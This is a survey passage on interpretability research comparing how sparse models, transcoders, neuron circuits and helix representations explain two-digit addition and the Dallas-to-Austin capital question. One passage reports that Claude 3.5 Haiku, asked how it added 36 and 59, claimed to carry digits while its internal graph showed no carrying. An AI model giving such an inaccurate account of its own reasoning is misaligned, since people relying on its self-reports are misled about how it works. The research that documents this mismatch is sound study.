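A circuit from a sparse model describes a model that nobody uses, and a dense model may do the same task differently. A related experiment supports this objection. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained existing models further so that their attention heads would attend to far fewer tokens. They penalised every connection between two tokens while holding the model's loss close to its original value. In OLMo-7B, only 0.44 per cent of the connections remained, while the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits had up to 100 times fewer edges.

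The mechanisms also seem to have changed. In GPT-2, only 40 to 50 per cent of the most important heads for two tasks were the same before and after the further training. Overlap is a rough measure of whether mechanisms match, but it was this low even though the models started from the original's weights and kept nearly the same loss. There is even less reason to expect a sparse model trained from scratch to use the same steps as a dense one.

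Defenders of the method can reply that a sparse model shows what a detailed circuit looks like when a researcher can follow every connection. Gao and colleagues hope that the same patterns of computation recur in dense models, which would tell researchers what to look for there. They found that sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens, and that both make the errors on long lists. This suggests that the models may compute in similar ways, though different mechanisms can produce the same errors.

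Sparse models can also help test other methods, because their units are known. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at a time. Its weights are not sparse, but its neurons are much easier to interpret than those of a dense model with the same loss. The researchers trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer and checked whether they recovered the directions that the real neurons write. The average cosine similarity with the closest match was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder.

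The test was favourable to both methods, since each had exactly as many features as the layer had neurons and the same limit on how many could be active. The transcoder reproduced the layer's output with an error of only 1 per cent, but its features were still far from a perfect match for the known neurons. Without those neurons for comparison, the low error would have made its features look more accurate than they were.

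A sparse circuit is only a source of hypotheses about ordinary, dense models. The prediction about long lists was tested in those models and could have failed. A researcher would need a similar test before applying any other part of the bracket circuit to them.

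## Two behaviours explained by different methods

Researchers have used several of these methods on the same behaviours, which makes it easier to see how the choice of method affects the explanation. The best examples are adding two-digit numbers and naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Some of the studies used different models, so their explanations may differ because of the model rather than the method.

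### An attribution graph for 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. After attention heads copy information about both numbers to the equals sign, the model works out the answer along several paths at once:

- On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature labelled "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any digit. This in turn activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
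- On the magnitude path, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This activates a feature for sums near 92.
- A third path works at a precision between these two.

Together, the paths determine the answer. For example, if the magnitude path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97 and another path gives a final digit of 5, the sum must be 95.

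In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude described the method people learn at school, saying it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But the graph for that conversation showed no sign of carrying and had the same kinds of features as the graph for the shorter prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues call "_6 + _9" a lookup-table feature because it resembles one entry in a memorised addition table. They also explain why the model needs a step like this. Suppose a single feature tried to detect every sum equal to 5 by adding a contribution from each number. If f is the feature's input, measured from its activation threshold, then

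f(1 + 4) + f(2 + 3) = f(1 + 3) + f(2 + 4)

Both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. The feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore needs at least one intermediate step between reading the two numbers and representing their sum.

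To test the graph, the researchers set groups of features to the negative of their normal values:

| Suppressed features | Result |
|---|---|
| Number ending in 6 | Last-digit path weakens and the answer becomes 98 |
| Number ending in 9 | Last-digit path weakens and the answer becomes 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | Magnitude path weakens, but the last-digit path does not |
| "_6 + _9" | Probability spreads over a range of about 5 numbers |
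| Sum ending in 95 | Probability spreads over a wider range |

The first three results are good evidence that the two paths are largely separate. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits, because a simple explanation that fits one answer fails for another. The model would get the last digit of 98 if it added 9 to itself, but by the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, and the model answered 91.

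The "_6 + _9" feature also has a role outside arithmetic prompts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the model can work out the last two digits of the year by adding 36 to 59. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "_9 + _9", the model predicted 1998. This is stronger evidence for the feature's label than the original graph, because the prompt was very different and the last digit still changed to 8, as expected.

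### From one sum to 10,000

To find out how far this explanation extends, Ameisen and colleagues ran every sum from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. They kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts, which left 2,931 features in their smaller 18-layer model, and calculated the virtual weights between them. This restriction removed much of the interference, and most of the remaining connections were easy to understand.

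The connections form a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. Features for one of the numbers connect to lookup-table features, which connect to features for properties of the sum. Many of these features also promote suitable answers directly. For example, the "_6 + _9" feature raises the logits of numbers ending in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

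These weights are the same for every sum, so they support a broader claim than the graph does. But they leave out how attention heads bring the two numbers together. They also describe addition as a large set of table entries, with no general rule for x + y.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by studying individual neurons. They tested addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, mainly Llama 3 8B. They first patched whole attention heads and MLP layers with their values from other arithmetic prompts. A few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, and the MLP layers from about the middle of the model onwards produce the answer.

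This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. The score depends on how close the right answer's logit is to the highest logit, so a circuit could score well even if a wrong answer had a slightly higher logit than the right one.

In the later MLP layers, 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5 per cent) were enough to keep faithfulness high for each operation. Nearly half of the neurons important for one operation were not important for the others. The researchers plotted when each neuron was active and sorted 91 per cent of them into types of simple rule, or heuristic. One neuron, for example, is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and promotes answers in that range. On "226 − 68 =", it slightly promotes 158, and other neurons also promote 158 through other heuristics.

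Nikankin and colleagues tested this by removing all the neurons for one type of heuristic at a time. On prompts that the heuristic should affect, accuracy fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 points, a larger drop than on other prompts. The model could often still answer because each prompt matches several heuristics. On average, prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but these neurons supported the right answer slightly less.

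The circuit shows which neurons matter for a given sum and what they contribute. But it represents them as an unordered collection, so it has no equivalent of the edge from "_6 + _9" to "sum ends in 5". The researchers also defined the heuristics themselves after looking at the plots, and different categories might have revealed a more regular pattern.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers instead of which units are active. They found that the activations for a number a in three models closely follow

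h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with a cosine and a sine for each period T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here C is a matrix fitted to the activations. The first entry places the number on a line, and each cosine and sine pair places it on a circle. A line and a circle together make a helix, so the researchers call the whole structure a generalised helix.

A model can add numbers on a circle by adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, the number 36 is at 0.6 of a full turn and 59 is at 0.9. These angles add up to 1.5 turns, which ends at the same place as half a turn, the position for numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles add up to 0.36 + 0.59 = 0.95 of a turn, the position for 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small transformers.

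The smaller circles may help because neighbouring positions on a large one are hard to distinguish. The numbers 95 and 96 are 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100 but on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

To check whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the logit of the right answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activations. A general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than this summary on some other tasks, such as integer division, so models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

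In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, attention heads copy the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. The missing part of this account is the addition itself. The model could use an identity such as

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this calculation in the model. Their evidence shows that the layers receive two helices and produce a third, but not how they do it.

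### How transcoders can break up geometry

The helix and the heuristics can describe the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's input follows a cosine with period 10 that peaks at 1 for sums ending in 5, falls to 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6, and is lower for the rest. If the neuron is active only when its input is above 0.9, it responds only to sums ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a heuristic for the last digit, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say the neuron reads a position on a circle.

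The same ambiguity affects transcoder features. In their joint report, Lindsey and colleagues write that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. The training loss doesn't reward a transcoder for preserving the relationships between inputs.

For example, two coordinates are enough to place the ten digits on a circle, but both are usually nonzero. A dictionary can instead use a separate feature for each digit, with only one active at a time, and reproduce every position perfectly with a smaller sparsity penalty. But the graph would show ten unrelated units, with no indication that 5 lies between 4 and 6. Adding two digits would seem to need a table with 55 entries, one for each unordered pair, whereas a single rule for adding angles covers every case.

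The dictionary may still contain the geometry even if the graph doesn't show it. In this example, the ten features could reproduce the positions only if their write directions were arranged in a circle. A researcher could check for this by comparing the write directions of related features.

A post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a toy model that computes absolute values. When the training data contains repeated examples, a transcoder can match the model's outputs while computing them differently, so it lacks mechanistic faithfulness. According to the post, the two mechanisms can differ only so much, because the transcoder has to match the model after every step.

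Lookup-table features are therefore weak evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a lookup table. They don't count much against it either, because a model that had memorised the table would probably produce similar features. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as broadly compatible with the Clock algorithm, but some important ones, such as a feature for numbers that start with 9, don't fit any of the algorithm's periods.

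### What would tell the accounts apart

One way to test whether the model adds angles is to rotate one input on the circle with period 10. If it does, a tenth of a turn should raise the last digit of every sum by one, with 9 going to 0. Moving the input halfway between two digits should split the probability between neighbouring answers. A lookup table has no entry for a halfway position, so its response would be harder to predict.

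Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a related experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. The model treats August as 8 and does ordinary addition when asked which month comes a certain number of months later. The researchers changed the sum's position on all the circles that represent it at once, and the model's answer changed to the matching month. This suggests that later layers read the sum from the circles, though the researchers had to make the circles many times larger than normal. The experiment changed only the sum, so it doesn't show how the model computed it.

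*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), the underlying study, has more direct evidence about that step. It traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons. They form separate clusters, each of which computes the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. The model uses the same neurons for plain sums and for questions about months. A table with one neuron for each pair of last digits would need at least 55 neurons, so these 28 can't be such a table.

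*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found matching periods in the same family of models without assuming a helix. It searched Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for neurons whose contribution to the answer depends on the remainder when the sum is divided by n. For n = 10, it found at least one neuron that strongly distinguished each of the ten possible last digits. For n from 2 to 9, it found only two clear neurons, one for n = 2 and one for n = 5. The study used the model's own neurons, so a dictionary can't have created this pattern.

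The neurons would have been hard to find from their automatic labels. One neuron contributes almost exclusively to sums ending in 1, but its label describes the word "and" in lists. The label may be accurate on general text, but it does not indicate the neuron's role in addition.

The evidence from these studies favours the view that Llama 3.1 8B calculates on circles, using neurons that each look like a simple heuristic. Similar experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku would be needed to show whether it does the same.

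### A feature graph for the capital of Texas

The second behaviour requires two facts instead of a calculation. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It could first identify the state as Texas, or it could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

The attribution graph of Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues contains both the two-step route and a shortcut from Dallas to the answer. On the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features for saying a capital. The features for Texas and for saying a capital then activate features for saying "Austin".

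When the researchers suppressed each group, the effects matched the two-step route:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital. The model named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the features for saying a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged.
- Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals.

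They then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the intermediate step, because changing only the state changed the answer to that state's capital. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues got the same result with Gemma 2. Some replacements that were not US states needed a stronger intervention, possibly because they fit less naturally into this circuit.

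The evidence for the shortcut is weaker. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) used a toy model with a known mechanism to show that CLTs can rewrite a circuit with several steps as a sum of one-step circuits. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin could be an error of this kind, or it could be real, since a model may well have memorised the two cities together. The replacement experiment shows only that the two-step route is strong enough to determine the answer, so it doesn't settle whether the shortcut exists.

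### A neuron circuit for the same question

The neuron study examined the same question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, along with 49 others about state capitals. It kept every neuron that supplied at least 0.5 per cent of the combined logits of the five most probable answers, apart from 12 neurons that were active on every task. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. The researchers then chose 23 with especially meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups:

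| Group | Neurons | Example of a label |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | "Is" after a reference to a state capital |
| Say "Austin" | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

These groups match the categories in the feature graph, which the researchers found striking because both the model and the units are different. But they already knew the categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, so some agreement was likely. The group names are also more precise than the neurons' labels. For example, one of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston.

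Steering the neurons provides better evidence. The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the groups' names. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for instance, the top answer became the capital of a different state.

They also tested the most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group on all 50 questions. Changing its activation made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most cases, such as "Texas" instead of "Austin". The neuron therefore has a similar role across the whole dataset, which a graph of a single prompt couldn't have shown.

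Each method makes up for a weakness of the other. The feature graph has more specific units, but a transcoder may have introduced some of its steps. The neuron circuit uses the model's real MLP units, which avoids this problem, but more than 200 neurons remain unexplained. The two circuits come from different models, so the neuron circuit supports the general idea of a two-step route but can't confirm the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

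### What neither circuit explains about facts

Both circuits show the model using the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, but not how it stores that fact. In the feature graph, the fact appears as edges from the "Texas" and "say a capital" features to the "say Austin" features. These edges show that the model makes the connection on this prompt, but they don't show which weights store it or whether the same weights also store other states' capitals.

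The neuron tested on 50 questions helps determine whether the model names a capital or a state, but it is involved for every state, so other units must determine which capital the model names.

Lindsey and colleagues' joint report makes the same point about attribution graphs in general. A graph can show how a model retrieves one fact, but it doesn't directly show how the model stores facts. To study storage, researchers would have to compare many facts and find the weights that connect each state to its capital. They could then change some of these weights and check whether only the intended fact changes.

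### The methods compared

Each method answers a different question about addition or capitals, as the table shows.

| Method and behaviour | Units | Edges | Scope | Treatment of superposition | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLT attribution graph, both behaviours | Learned features | Linear contributions, exact for the replacement model | One prompt | Separates concepts into features, but may break up geometry | Which steps led to this answer? |
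| Global weights, addition | Learned features active on sums | Virtual weights along the direct route | 10,000 sums | Uses features and limits interference by studying one domain | How can these features affect each other on any sum? |
| Bag of heuristics, addition | Heads and MLP layers, then neurons | None between neurons; patching measures effects on the answer | A dataset for each operation | Does not separate concepts that share a neuron | Which neurons support the answer, and for which sums? |
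| Helix, addition | Fitted lines and circles, then heads, MLP layers and neurons | Effects of patching | 10,000 sums | Looks for one known structure in the activations | How does the model represent the numbers and their sum? |
| Clusters of neurons in layer 18, addition | 28 neurons, grouped by period | Clusters read from and write to circles | Several tasks that involve addition | Groups neurons but does not split them | Which neurons compute each part of the sum? |
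| Neuron circuit, both behaviours | Positive and negative activations of MLP neurons | Gradient attributions with nonlinear steps made linear | One prompt at a time, then compared across a dataset | Separates a neuron's two signs but not concepts that share a sign | Which of the model's own neurons carry each step? |
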